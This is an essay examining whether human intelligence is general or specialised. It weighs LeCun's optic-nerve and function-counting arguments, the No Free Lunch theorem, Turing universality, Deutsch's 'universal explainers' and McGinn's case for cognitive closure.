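Few people would deny that humans have some blind spots, but LeCun claims they are so vast that human intelligence counts as specialised. He and others have defended this claim with a theorem about learning, a calculation about the optic nerve, and the example of chess.

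### From Chollet's essay to the 2026 paper

François Chollet gave an early version of this argument in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", which disputed the idea that an AI slightly cleverer than people could quickly design far cleverer successors. Chollet wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that the No Free Lunch theorem establishes this. He argued that an octopus is specialised in being an octopus, and a human in being human. He asked whether a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days on the sea floor, since the brain is built for hands that grab and eyes in a head that turns. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, quotes and answers the essay.

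In a 2019 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, LeCun made a related argument about the human eye. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. LeCun imagined cutting them and inserting a device that shuffles their signals in a fixed pattern. He was sure that the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, would never learn to see as well as it normally does, even if the operation were done in infancy. Its neurons connect mostly to their neighbours, which suits ordinary vision because neighbouring points in an image are usually related. After the shuffle, signals from neighbouring points would arrive far apart.

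LeCun then counted the yes-or-no questions that someone could ask about a million fibres, and concluded that the visual cortex can answer only a tiny fraction of them. When the interviewer objected that the brain seems impressively adaptable, he replied that it seems so because people can't imagine tasks outside their comprehension.

LeCun again called humans "highly specialized" in the 2024 lecture that Currin reported, and in December 2025 he told a podcast that general intelligence was "complete BS". Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every computable environment. According to The Decoder, Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in the kinds of problem it learns from, but he still called brains "extremely general", partly because he thinks they could in theory learn anything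 computable.

LeCun, Goldfeder, Wyder and Shwartz-Ziv replied in their February 2026 paper, which denies that people have either kind of intelligence. They argue that a real brain can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of the possible functions, whatever a brain could do with unlimited time and memory.

### What chess shows

LeCun's favourite example of human weakness is chess, a problem that everybody can imagine. He said on the podcast that "we suck" at it because looking ahead takes more speed and memory than people have. A typical position allows about 30 moves, so looking four moves ahead, two for each player, means considering roughly 30⁴ = 810,000 sequences. Looking six ahead means considering about 729 million. Human players examine only a few of these.

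Goldfeder and colleagues apply the point to Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history. Carlsen loses to computer programs that are not particularly hard to write. The researchers conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that people overlook this because humans in general are bad at chess.

Hassabis replied that it is amazing that humans invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Carlsen has limited memory and time for each move, so nobody should expect him to play perfectly.

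Carlsen's defeats by chess programs show how well people play chess, not how many kinds of problem they can handle. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves cite a finding from ecology that a generalist organism has traits suited to several environments but never the best combination for any one of them. If humans are generalists, we should therefore expect them to lose to specialists at the specialists' own tasks, as Carlsen does to a program that can't cook dinner or learn Norwegian.

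Hassabis's reply does address the range of human intelligence, but chess is a weak example. People designed the game for other people to play, so it could hardly lie outside what they can imagine. The 747 is better evidence, because people did not design the way air behaves. But no list of human achievements could show that people can conceive of every problem.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Chollet's essay and the 2026 paper both appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem. According to this theorem, no method of learning or searching does better than any other, even random guessing, when results are averaged equally over all possible problems.

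A small case is enough to see why. Suppose the mushrooms on an island are either red or brown and either spotted or plain, and that each of these four kinds is either safe or poisonous. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible arrangements. A visitor finds out that both red kinds are poisonous and that the plain brown kind is safe. Only two of the 16 arrangements fit:

| Mushroom | Arrangement A | Arrangement B |
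|---|---|---|
| Red, spotted | Poisonous | Poisonous |
| Red, plain | Poisonous | Poisonous |
| Brown, plain | Safe | Safe |
| Brown, spotted | Safe | Poisonous |

If A and B are equally likely, someone who guesses that the spotted brown mushroom is safe will be right half the time, and so will someone who guesses that it is unsafe. Many people would guess that it is safe, because then colour alone would explain everything.

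The same is true whatever the visitor learned about the first three kinds. They have eight possible sets of answers, and each set leaves two arrangements that disagree about the fourth kind. Any guessing strategy is right in one arrangement of each pair, or 8 of the 16. A visitor who always chose the less plausible answer would be right in exactly as many arrangements as one who always chose the more plausible answer.

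The result is the same with more kinds of mushroom. For any kind the visitor hasn't tested, each remaining arrangement can be paired with another that differs only in whether that kind is safe or poisonous, so the kind is safe in half of the remaining arrangements and poisonous in the other half.

The proof is sound, but it depends on giving all 16 arrangements equal weight, which means assuming that you can learn nothing about the fourth mushroom from the other three. A visitor who expects colour to matter has a prior, an assumption that a learner brings to a problem before seeing any data. This prior helps on islands where mushrooms of the same colour tend to contain the same poisons, and misleads where they tend not to. The theorem does not establish which sort of island people live on.

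Chollet made much the same point himself in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He notes that the theorem weights all problems equally, whereas the laws of physics make this universe a special environment in which some tasks matter much more than others. He also describes innate priors as the source of people's ability to learn, rather than a restriction on it. These probably include the assumptions that objects don't vanish, that some things act to achieve goals, that small quantities can be added, and that space has distances and directions. He still believes human intelligence is highly specialised, but supports this mainly with examples of what people do badly.

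The computer scientist Scott Aaronson criticised the 2017 essay more sharply. He described the theorem as the trivial statement that nothing beats brute-force search on random problems, and didn't think anything useful about the limits of AI followed from it.

The no-free-lunch theorem applies equally to every learner and every search, so it can't show anything particular about humans. For example, B cells improve their antibodies partly because a mutated antibody often binds about as well as its parent, so a good antibody is a promising place to start. If we averaged over all possible problems, how well the parent binds would tell us nothing about how well its offspring bind, and the immune system would do no better than blind trial and error.

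Goldfeder and colleagues also put the idea in terms of energy. A system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at them. This argument would be decisive if the tasks had nothing in common, but one skill can help with many tasks. For example, the effort a child puts into learning to read also helps them learn law, cookery and chess openings.

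### More and less general ways to predict a coin

Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but denies that it makes all methods equally general. His reply to Chollet ranks several ways of predicting a series of coin flips, where the coin may be biased or follow a pattern.

The narrowest method always gives heads a 73% chance. Nothing can beat it if the coin really does land heads 73% of the time, but it can't adjust to any other coin. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula from the eighteenth century, learns from the flips so far:

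chance of heads = (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

Before the first flip, the formula gives 1/2. After four heads in a row, it gives 5/6. After about 200 flips, it does almost as well on the 73% coin as the method designed for that coin, and it also works on a 7% coin.

But Laplace's rule ignores the order of the flips. Suppose the sequence so far is heads, tails, tails, repeated four times. With four heads in 12 flips, the rule gives the next flip a 5/14 chance of heads, or about 36%. A person sees the pattern and is nearly certain that heads comes next.

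Solomonoff induction is even more general. It is a mathematical ideal that considers every computer program that could have produced the sequence and gives more weight to shorter ones. It can learn any pattern that a short program can generate. No real computer could carry it out, but it shows that a method can in principle be far more general than a person.

None of these methods has an advantage if the coin is fair and the flips are independent. The more flexible ones lose little accuracy in that case. Laplace's rule, for example, soon gives predictions close to 50%. Yudkowsky concludes that generality has a disadvantage, but a small one. If every sequence were equally likely, a thousand heads in a row would be no reason to expect another, and no mind could learn from experience.

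In the actual world, then, it makes sense to call one mind more general than another. MIRI gives the example of the Moon, where octopuses can't work but people can, because the Moon has enough in common with the Earth for their ways of learning to keep working. Yudkowsky grants that the part of the human brain that controls movement may be too specialised to run an octopus's body. But he expects people could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, as they learn to fly aircraft.

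This is a good reply to the claim that the theorem rules out general intelligence, but it is less useful for deciding how general people are. The ranking puts people above Laplace's rule and below Solomonoff induction, but people could be close to either.

### Counting the functions

LeCun's count is meant to show how much lies out of reach. He treats each fibre of the optic nerve as either on or off. A yes-or-no function assigns an answer to every possible pattern of fibres; one such function might answer yes to exactly those patterns that show a cat. The number of functions grows extremely fast:

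| Fibres | Possible patterns | Yes-or-no functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 2^1,000,000 | 2^(2^1,000,000) |

The second row is the mushroom problem again, with colour and pattern as the two fibres.

The number of functions that one brain could compute has an upper limit. Suppose a brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and 32 bits are enough to record the strength of each. Recording all the strengths then takes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, which allows 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different settings. If each setting computes one function, the brain could compute at most that many functions.

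We can compare the two totals by their exponents. The exponent for the brain, 3.2 × 10¹⁵, has 16 digits, while the exponent for all the functions, 2^1,000,000, has 301,030. The brain's share is so close to zero that errors in the synapse estimates make no difference. With these estimates, the possible functions outnumber the brain's settings once there are 52 fibres. If the brain had a million times as many bits, they would outnumber its settings at 72 fibres.

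LeCun is right that people can compute almost none of these functions, but the same is true of anything made of matter. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A computer that used all of them, with one bit stored in each, could not be set to compute every yes-or-no function of even 266 fibres. By LeCun's measure, this computer would be ridiculously specialised, and so would an octopus, a person and any AI. Goldfeder and colleagues might accept that, since they doubt that any finite system could be general. But then the count does not distinguish humans from anything else.

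### Most of the functions have no pattern

The kind of functions included in the count also matters. We can write any yes-or-no function as a list of answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A function with a pattern has a description shorter than its list. For example, "yes if more than half the fibres are on" takes one line, but the full list of answers would not fit in the universe.

Hardly any functions have a description like this. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 binary digits, but fewer than 2⁹⁰ computer programs shorter than 90 binary digits. Each program produces at most one string, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten digits shorter than the string. The same reasoning applies to strings of any length. The length of the shortest program that produces a string is called its Kolmogorov complexity, the measure named in the title of *The No Free Lunch Theorem,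 Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023).

Nearly all the functions in LeCun's count are therefore enormous lists of unrelated answers. To set one as a problem, someone would have to supply the whole list, which would have about 10^301,030 entries. Nobody could learn one from examples either, because the answers already seen would give no clue to the rest. A more intelligent mind would also need the list, so it would have no advantage over a person here.

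*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that the learning problems people care about share a good deal of structure, and that patternless data are extremely rare in practice. Neural networks can learn so many different things despite the No Free Lunch theorem because their built-in biases suit the structure that real problems tend to have. More generally, a bias toward simple answers is enough for learning wherever the data are simple.

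LeCun could reply that people care about structured problems because those are the only ones they can recognise. Even so, the number of problems we cannot imagine doesn't show that human intelligence is specialised, because being unable to find a pattern where there is none isn't a limitation.

To measure human blindness, we would have to count only functions that have some structure to find. If we count every function whose shortest description fits into the 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits we allowed the brain, there are at most about twice as many functions as brain settings, so the vast disproportion between them disappears. Many settings may compute the same function, and many short descriptions may specify the same one, so these totals don't show whether a brain could compute most of these structured functions or hardly any.

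### Structure that people might miss

The shuffled optic nerve is better evidence for LeCun's view than his count is, because it is a problem with structure. An exact list of where each of the million signals has gone would take about 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 megabytes, the size of an ordinary digital photograph. A computer with this list could restore the picture at once. If LeCun is right about the visual cortex, the cortex would fail at a problem that is easy for a simple machine. Nobody has performed the operation on a person, but LeCun expects the cortex to fail because its neurons connect mostly to their neighbours, which is a plausible reason.

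However, the visual cortex is only part of a person. Someone who could record the shuffled signals might notice that certain fibres tend to switch on and off together. Neighbouring points in a scene often have similar brightness, so those fibres probably carry signals from neighbouring points, and with enough recordings a computer could rebuild the map. This resembles Yudkowsky's answer about the octopus robot. A person can sometimes solve a problem by deliberate reasoning even when a specialised part of their brain cannot.

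Chollet gives similar examples in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). People are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a flat map. When they have to find the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest unvisited point. They are excellent at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, worse in three and effectively unable to do it in four. Chollet suggests that this is because people solve such puzzles with brain systems that evolved for getting around on the ground.

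These examples show that unaided human thinking handles some kinds of problem better than others. A mind without this bias would find the longest route about as easily as the shortest. But people can imagine all of these problems. Mathematicians describe four-dimensional shapes precisely, although they can't picture them, and anyone can write down the rule for finding long routes and follow it. Chollet acknowledges that people can extend the range of problems they can solve by working together and using outside resources, though he thinks each extension is small and falls well short of universality.

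LeCun's closest example of a truly hidden problem comes from his remarks about heat. Physicists describe a gas by a few quantities, such as its pressure, volume and temperature. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, each of which needs six numbers to specify its position and velocity. Physicists leave out nearly all of this information in the usual description and treat it as disorder. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, LeCun suggested that the molecules may be moving in a strongly structured way that people are "not wired to perceive".

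Physicists know of one such structure. When a gas escapes from a bottle into a sealed room, the motions of the molecules still depend on where they started. If someone could reverse every motion at once, the gas would flow back into the bottle. People can't see this dependence, and no measurement of pressure or temperature reveals it, but physicists worked it out from the laws of motion.

So LeCun's argument works only if there is structure that people could not conceive of even with instruments and mathematics. Structure that they merely cannot perceive is not enough, because people cannot perceive radio waves, or find their way in the dark by echoes as a bat does, but they have built radios and sonar.

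There may well be problems that humans cannot imagine. Yudkowsky remarks that a person in 1517 who saw the design of a modern air conditioner would not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure. That person had no way of noticing what they were missing. But people in 1517 had the same kind of brain as people today, and someone could have taught them the physics they lacked, whereas a chimpanzee could not be taught to understand the design.

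LeCun is right that there may be structured problems people cannot understand, just as there are some that chimpanzees cannot, and that human intelligence would still seem as general to people as it does now. But his enormous number doesn't show how many such problems there are, because almost all the problems it includes are patternless lists that no mind could understand.

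## Does being able to compute anything make humans general?

Demis Hassabis answered LeCun with a result from the theory of computation. A single machine can simulate every other machine, and a person with enough paper can simulate that machine. This seems to imply that humans can solve any problem a machine can.

### One machine that can imitate the rest

The result comes from Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). Turing began with a person calculating on squared paper. He assumed that the person uses a limited set of symbols, sees only a few squares at once and has a limited number of "states of mind". The person's next step depends only on the symbols in view and the current state of mind. A machine can do the same work if it reads and writes on a paper tape, one square at a time, and follows a table of instructions.

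His first example has four states:

| State | What the machine does | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes 0 and moves one square right | 2 |
| 2 | Moves one square right | 3 |
| 3 | Writes 1 and moves one square right | 4 |
| 4 | Moves one square right | 1 |

Anyone can run this machine with a pencil and a blank strip of squares. Starting in state 1, they write 0, skip a square, write 1, skip a square and begin again, which produces 010101 and so on for ever. The skipped squares leave room for the rough notes that harder calculations need.

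Turing then converted such tables into numbers. This one becomes 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317. Because a table can be written as a string of digits, it can go on the tape of another machine. Turing designed a universal machine that reads the table, finds the row that applies, writes down what the first machine would do and repeats. Its own table never changes, but it can imitate any machine whose table is on its tape.

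Turing argued that a machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by a fixed method. He admitted that the argument had to appeal to intuition, because nobody can list every possible method. The case for human generality needs the reverse claim, that a person can calculate whatever a machine can, and this is easier to support. Anyone who can look up a row in a table and copy a symbol can carry out the universal machine's steps by hand, and with unlimited paper and time they could run any program.

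Even then, there would be some problems that no general method could solve. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every machine, whether it will ever print a 0. In short, if such a program existed, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict its own output. The second program would print a 0 if the prediction was "never" and only 1s otherwise, so the prediction would be wrong either way. This limit applies to every computer as well as to people, so it doesn't show that humans are specialised.

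### From running programs to learning

The Decoder reports that Hassabis called both the human brain and AI foundation models (large models trained on broad data) "approximate Turing Machines". He argued that such a system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

Turing's universal machine doesn't learn. It follows the table of instructions on its tape, which someone else has to supply. But a person could follow a program that searches for other programs. It would try them all, shortest first, until one reproduced the data seen so far. It would give each program a little more time on every round, so that one that never finished couldn't hold up the rest.

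If some program can produce the data, this search will eventually find one. But there are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 binary digits, and a person who tested one per second would need about three trillion times the age of the universe to test them all. A laptop with enough memory could run the same search, so this ability does not distinguish people from laptops.

Even with unlimited time, no computable learner can learn to predict every computable sequence. For any such learner, there is a computable sequence in which each item is the opposite of what the learner predicts. For example, Laplace's rule estimates the chance of heads from the flips so far. It fails on a sequence that has tails whenever the rule gives heads a chance of at least 1/2, and heads otherwise. The estimate starts at 1/2, so the first flip is tails. It then falls to 1/3, so the second is heads. It returns to 1/2, so the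 third is tails, and then falls to 2/5, so the fourth is heads.

The sequence alternates tails, heads, tails, heads, for ever. Turing's four-state machine prints the same sequence, with 0 for tails and 1 for heads. A child would soon spot the pattern, but Laplace's rule never gives the outcome that actually comes next more than an even chance. If a brain is a Turing machine, there is a computable sequence that it would fail to predict in the same way. A different learner might predict that sequence but would fail on another. Hassabis's claim is therefore too strong if taken literally, though the same exception applies to every possible AI.

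### One second of a cell's life, by hand

In his reply to Hassabis, LeCun granted that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper is Turing-complete, but objected that people are terribly inefficient at most computations. Goldfeder and colleagues call it "far from an obvious fact" that brains are even approximately Turing-complete, and think the practical limits on real people matter more than whether they are.

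A rough estimate shows how much the words "given enough time" can hide. Suppose someone wants to simulate one second of a cell's chemistry by hand. They work eight hours a day, every day of the year, and make no mistakes. The time they need depends on how much detail they include:

| Simulation | Steps | Time per step | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fast-growing bacterium, counting only reactions that use ATP, its main energy carrier | 10 million | 1 minute | 57 years |
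| The minimal cell that Thornburg and colleagues simulated | 82 trillion | 10 seconds | 78 million years |
| A human cell, following every atom | 5 × 10²⁸ | 1 minute | 3 × 10²³ years |

The first row assumes that the bacterium uses ten million molecules of ATP per second. The second starts from the six days the computer took to simulate 105 minutes of the cell's life, or about 82 seconds of computing per simulated second, and assumes that the computer did a trillion arithmetic steps per second. The third assumes 10¹⁴ atoms and a new calculation for each atom every 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds.

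These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but that would barely change the conclusion. Even the crudest simulation takes most of a lifetime, and someone who made one mistake in every thousand steps would make 10,000 mistakes. LeCun is right that being able to run any program gives a real person almost no practical ability to simulate a cell by hand.

The estimate doesn't show that people can't understand cells, though. A physiologist can explain how insulin lowers blood sugar without tracking individual ATP molecules, and someone who had spent 57 years on the first simulation might still not know why the cell behaved as it did.

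### A rule that can compute anything

Another objection is that some Turing-complete systems are so simple that nobody would call them intelligent. Rule 110 is a famous example. It works on a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. The next row has a 0 under a cell if that cell and its right-hand neighbour are both 0, or if that cell and both its neighbours are 1. It has a 1 under every other cell.

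Starting from a single 1 with zeros on either side, Rule 110 produces 11, then 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001. Matthew Cook published a proof in 2004 that it can carry out any computation, given the right starting row. But someone has to work out that row, which contains both the program and the data, because the rule has no way to find a chess program, for example, or to detect that it is running one.

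So being Turing-complete isn't enough to make something a general intelligence. Hassabis could reply that people also invent programs, as they invented chess. That is true, and it is much better evidence of generality, but it rests on what people have managed to invent, and Turing's theorem adds little to it.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, goes further than Hassabis. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argues that all thinking is computation and that any universal computer can imitate any other. He concludes that human brains can think anything an artificial mind could, apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can remove. His argument rests on a premise from physics that a program can in principle imitate any physical process to any level of detail, which he sets out in an essay on the Oxford Martin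 School's website.

Deutsch calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can create any explanation that can be created. The online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* in which he replies to the astronomer Martin Rees. Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch answers that if the problem is speed or memory, people can use computers, just as they have long used pencil and paper. If the problem is anything else, he says, Rees's claim amounts to saying that the world can't be explained, which Deutsch compares to believing in the supernatural.

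A thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle challenges the first half of this answer. In 1980 he imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and by following the rules the man copies out answers that a fluent speaker could have written. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Many philosophers reply that the man and the rulebook together understand Chinese, but they concede that the man himself doesn't. That is enough to create a problem for Deutsch, because someone might likewise use a computer to run an explanation that they can't follow.

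A commenter in the same discussion gives a more ordinary example. A child in kindergarten could probably learn to perform every step needed for simple logic. The child still wouldn't know what the steps were for, and couldn't work them out again after forgetting them.

Deutsch distinguishes running a program from understanding it. He reserves "thinking" for creating explanations, which he believes people do by making guesses and criticising them. He also held that the AI programs of 2019 could not think, although they ran on universal computers. So by his own account, people need a program that creates explanations as well as universal hardware, and he has to show that the human program can create every explanation.

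His support for that is weaker. In the book he only tentatively assumes that people gained the various abilities involved all at once, because he knows of no good argument for separating them. And a chimpanzee's failure to understand quantum theory isn't supernatural, so a human failure to understand something else need not be either. Deutsch can answer that chimpanzees don't create explanations at all, whereas any mind that does can create all of them. That may be right, but it is what Rees was questioning. Turing's result doesn't settle whether there is a limit to the concepts humans can have.

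Deutsch's account of history makes it hard to test his claim that humans are universal explainers. He thinks early humans could already create explanations, yet made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years because their cultures suppressed new ideas. If universal explainers can explain so little for that long, then no failure to explain something, however long, would count against the claim.

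### Can people model anything?

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), Thane Ruthenis argues that people can model any mathematical object, and that they handle complicated ones through abstraction, by grouping the parts. A chess player thinks about a strategy instead of a long series of moves, and an economist thinks about a market instead of thousands of traders. On this view, if everything in the world can be described mathematically, people can understand any system. Some systems may be too big to hold in mind, but pen and paper help, and Ruthenis regards the remaining limits as only quantitative.

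A person with a small working memory can understand something large by grouping its parts, but only if the group behaves more simply than the parts do. For example, astronomers can predict a planet's orbit without knowing where each of its rocks is. Grouping may not simplify a cell in which hundreds of genes affect one another.

To "model" something can mean to state how it works or to predict what it will do, and Ruthenis's argument supports the first much better than the second. Rule 110 shows the difference. Anyone can learn the rule in a minute, so in one sense people can model it completely. But because Rule 110 can simulate any computer, Turing's proof applies to it too. No general method can tell, for every starting row, whether a given pattern will ever appear, and often people can only run the rule and wait to see whether it does.

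A commenter on his post objects that a system needs little more than some memory and a fixed set of rules for using it to be Turing-complete. Many animals have these, and computers have had them for decades. Finding useful things to run is the difficult part, and people do that slowly, by experimenting and learning from one another.

Ruthenis accepts that Turing-completeness is only a prerequisite for general intelligence, which he says also requires a way of planning that can use any new concept as soon as the mind has formed it. He imagines someone who has forgotten noughts and crosses, hears the rules again and has an hour to think before playing against a machine that moves at random. They would win easily. Before playing even an imaginary game, they could see from the rules that the centre square is valuable.

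This is a better argument than the one from Turing-completeness, because it rests on something that people do and Rule 110 doesn't. But noughts and crosses is a tiny game that people designed for people, and success at it doesn't show that the same ability would work on every concept. Someone would have to test people on unfamiliar problems to find out how far the ability extends.

### Do tools count?

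The arguments from Hassabis, Deutsch and Ruthenis all depend on something outside the brain. A brain has finite memory, so strictly speaking it is Turing-complete only with an unlimited supply of paper. Anyone who uses the theorem to defend human generality is already counting what people can do with a tool, and it is hard to see why they should then exclude computers.

The answer changes the verdict on several of the problems that critics cite:

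| What counts as the thinker | Can it run any program? | Can it control blood sugar in type 1 diabetes? | Can it match the best chess programs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mind alone | No | No | No |
| A mind with unlimited paper | Yes, in unlimited time | No | Only without a clock |
| A mind with computers, instruments and drugs | Yes, within the computer's memory | Largely | Yes, by running one |

Goldfeder and colleagues insist on judging people under real constraints. That is a fair reply to anyone who assumes unlimited time, but it also weakens their own argument, because real people solve problems with tools such as paper, insulin pumps and chess programs. Judging people without these tools doesn't reflect the conditions they actually work in.

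But using a tool can't be enough to count as solving a problem. A diabetic dog whose owner injects it with insulin hasn't solved the problem of blood sugar. The owner hasn't solved all of it either, since other people discovered insulin and worked out how to make it. If the credit goes to everyone involved, it goes to an institution or a whole tradition of medicine rather than to a single mind.

The commenter who thought the bar for Turing-completeness was low would agree with this. On that view, other animals may learn in much the same way as people, and humans pulled ahead because language and culture let them accumulate what they learned. Generality would then belong to societies more than to brains. Ruthenis replies that a species needs general intelligence before it can have language and culture. Both views could be partly right, because a person raised without culture would invent very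 little, while a chimpanzee raised among books doesn't learn to read.

It also matters who found the method. Engineers wrote the rule an insulin pump follows and can explain why it works, so it seems fair to treat the pump as an extension of their thinking. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026 is harder to classify. He found it with Claude and did not yet understand all of its arguments. If Claude counts as part of human intelligence because people built it, then humans can solve whatever their machines can solve, and comparing humans with machines no longer makes sense. Even then, the proof would count as something people have solved, but it has so far added little to what they understand.

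## Are some subjects permanently closed to human understanding?

Deutsch believes that people can create any explanation that can be created. Several philosophers believe instead that people will never understand some subjects, however much time, paper and computing power they have. No teacher could get a monkey to understand electrons, and on this view humans are equally unable to understand some things. Philosophers call this cognitive closure. A mind is cognitively closed to a subject if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to a correct theory of that subject.

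### Why a mind might have limits

The linguist Noam Chomsky divides unanswered questions into problems, which human minds can solve, and mysteries, which they can't. The line falls in different places for different species. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) gives the example of a prime-number maze, in which a rat has to turn at the second, third, fifth, seventh and eleventh junctions. The rat will never learn the rule, because it has no concept of a prime number. But ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways that people can match only with instruments.

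Chomsky thinks limits like these are unavoidable, because whatever gives a mind its abilities also restricts it. The genes that make a human embryo grow arms and legs prevent it from growing wings. Without such constraints, an embryo would become a shapeless creature moulded by accidents of its surroundings. In the same way, the mental structure that makes some theories easy for people to find must prevent them from finding others. Chomsky calls this a truism for anyone who accepts that humans are organisms.

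The first half of the argument is consistent with the mushroom example, which showed that a learner with no assumptions learns nothing. But an assumption that makes some theories easier to find may only slow the search for others, rather than rule them out. People can also use tools to get around biological limits, as they do when they fly in aircraft without having grown wings.

Chomsky also answers Deutsch, who holds that progress in explanation has no bounds, by pointing out that something can be infinite and still have limits. English has infinitely many sentences, none of them Greek, and the whole numbers go on for ever without including the square root of two. This is a good reply to the argument that people can explain everything because they can go on explaining for ever. However, an English speaker can learn Greek or read a translation. The examples show only that human thought could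 have limits of this kind.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) uses "epistemic boundedness" for the idea that the mind's own make-up limits the problems people can solve, and so what they can know. According to *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020), he thought that any mind must have some built-in structure that restricts the thoughts it can have, and that the notion of an unbounded mind is incoherent. This would apply to octopuses, people, aliens and machines alike, so, like the No Free Lunch theorem, it can't show that humans are especially narrow.

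Such limits also differ in how serious they are. *Epistemic boundedness* (1993) distinguishes limits on a mind's stock of concepts from limits on how it can combine them, on which hypotheses it can arrive at, and on what its machinery can carry out. A notebook may help when memory runs out, and someone else can suggest a hypothesis that a person would never have thought of. A missing concept looks harder to supply from outside, but people do manage to borrow concepts from others. Most people who talk about the Higgs boson, for example, rely on physicists to know what it is.

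Thomas Nagel, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), uses an analogy to support the claim that reality extends beyond what humans can conceive. People with a permanent mental age of nine can think and talk about much of the world, but they will never understand general relativity. Nagel imagines a world in which everyone is like this. Relativity would still be true there, although nobody could conceive of it. He then imagines beings as far above us as we are above the people in that world. These beings could truthfully list things that we cannot conceive of, and the list would still be true if the beings did not exist.

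Nagel's comparison is effective against the view that only conceivable things can be real. It doesn't show that human adults are in the position of the nine-year-olds, but his argument requires only that they could be.

Boudry and colleagues summarise the psychologist Steven Pinker's reason to think that some subjects are permanently closed to us. Natural selection tends to produce solutions to immediate problems that use few resources. Our ancestors did not need to understand the universe to raise children, so a brain that could understand it would have been a waste. But they did not need quantum mechanics either, so the same reasoning in the Stone Age would have wrongly predicted that people would never find out how atoms behave.

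### McGinn's argument about consciousness

The best-known attempt to identify a particular closed subject is Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). When someone looks at a lemon, their experience of yellow depends on activity in their brain. Nobody can explain why activity in brain cells feels like anything when activity in the kidneys doesn't. McGinn argues that this question has an ordinary scientific answer that humans can never find.

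McGinn begins by assuming that some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains consciousness, because the alternative would be a miracle. We don't have to know an explanation to be confident that there is one. Biologists, for example, are confident that life arose from lifeless matter by some natural process, even if they never learn the details. People could look for P in their own experience or in the brain, and McGinn tries to show that both searches must fail.

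People know what yellow looks like through introspection, or attention to their own experience, but even the closest attention doesn't show them how that experience depends on their brain. McGinn adds an argument that draws on Nagel's earlier work on bats. People cannot grasp what it is like to perceive the world by echoes, just as someone blind from birth cannot grasp what it is like to see red. A general theory of how brains produce experience would have to cover bats, and nobody could fully understand that part without understanding the bat's experience. So even people who had explained their own consciousness would still lack the general theory.

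Someone who examines a living brain sees shapes and colours and, with instruments, cells and electrical signals, but not the experience of yellow. Human senses present things arranged in space, and McGinn thinks no arrangement of things in space could make it clear why there is any experience at all. He asks readers to imagine a perceptible property of the brain that would make this clear, and expects them to fail.

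Scientists often discover things they can't perceive, so the argument needs another step. McGinn suggests that people formed the concept of a molecule by thinking of ordinary objects on a smaller scale. Scientists introduce a hidden property when they need it to explain what they have observed. What they observe in the brain is physical, and he thinks physical properties are enough to explain it, so scientists would never have a reason to introduce P.

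McGinn attributes the difficulty to the kind of problem consciousness poses rather than its complexity. Consciousness appeared early in evolution, so P, the property of the brain that explains it, may be quite simple. Our descendants wouldn't be helped by larger brains if they still formed concepts from perception and introspection. A very different mind might find the answer easily, though McGinn leaves open whether such a mind is possible.

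The step from brain data is the weakest in McGinn's argument. Researchers usually ask people what they are experiencing while recording their brain activity, so the data include experiences as well as cells, and explaining those data would require a property that links the two. McGinn could correctly reply that matching experiences to brain activity doesn't explain why they match. But he has to show that no concept people could invent would explain it, and his main evidence is that nobody can imagine one.

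### Questions that people can ask

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with monkeys. He argued that a monkey can't understand questions about electrons, let alone the answers, whereas people can ask how the brain produces consciousness. Boudry and colleagues quote a later version of his point, that anyone who frames a supposedly unanswerable question has already started the kind of inquiry that might answer it.

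McGinn's paper already contained the reply that a mind can ask a question without being able to answer it. He describes a mind that can form ideas only of things it has perceived, and calls it "Humean" after David Hume, who believed that human minds work like this. Such a mind could notice that the pressure of a gas rises with its temperature and wonder why, but it could never find out, because the explanation involves molecules, which it can't perceive.

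This shows that Dennett's point is not a proof, but the point still weakens the case for closure. The Humean mind is imaginary, and the real animals that make closure seem obvious can't even ask the questions they can't answer. Rats, for example, don't wonder about prime numbers, so they are weak evidence that people could ask a question and be unable to understand its answer.

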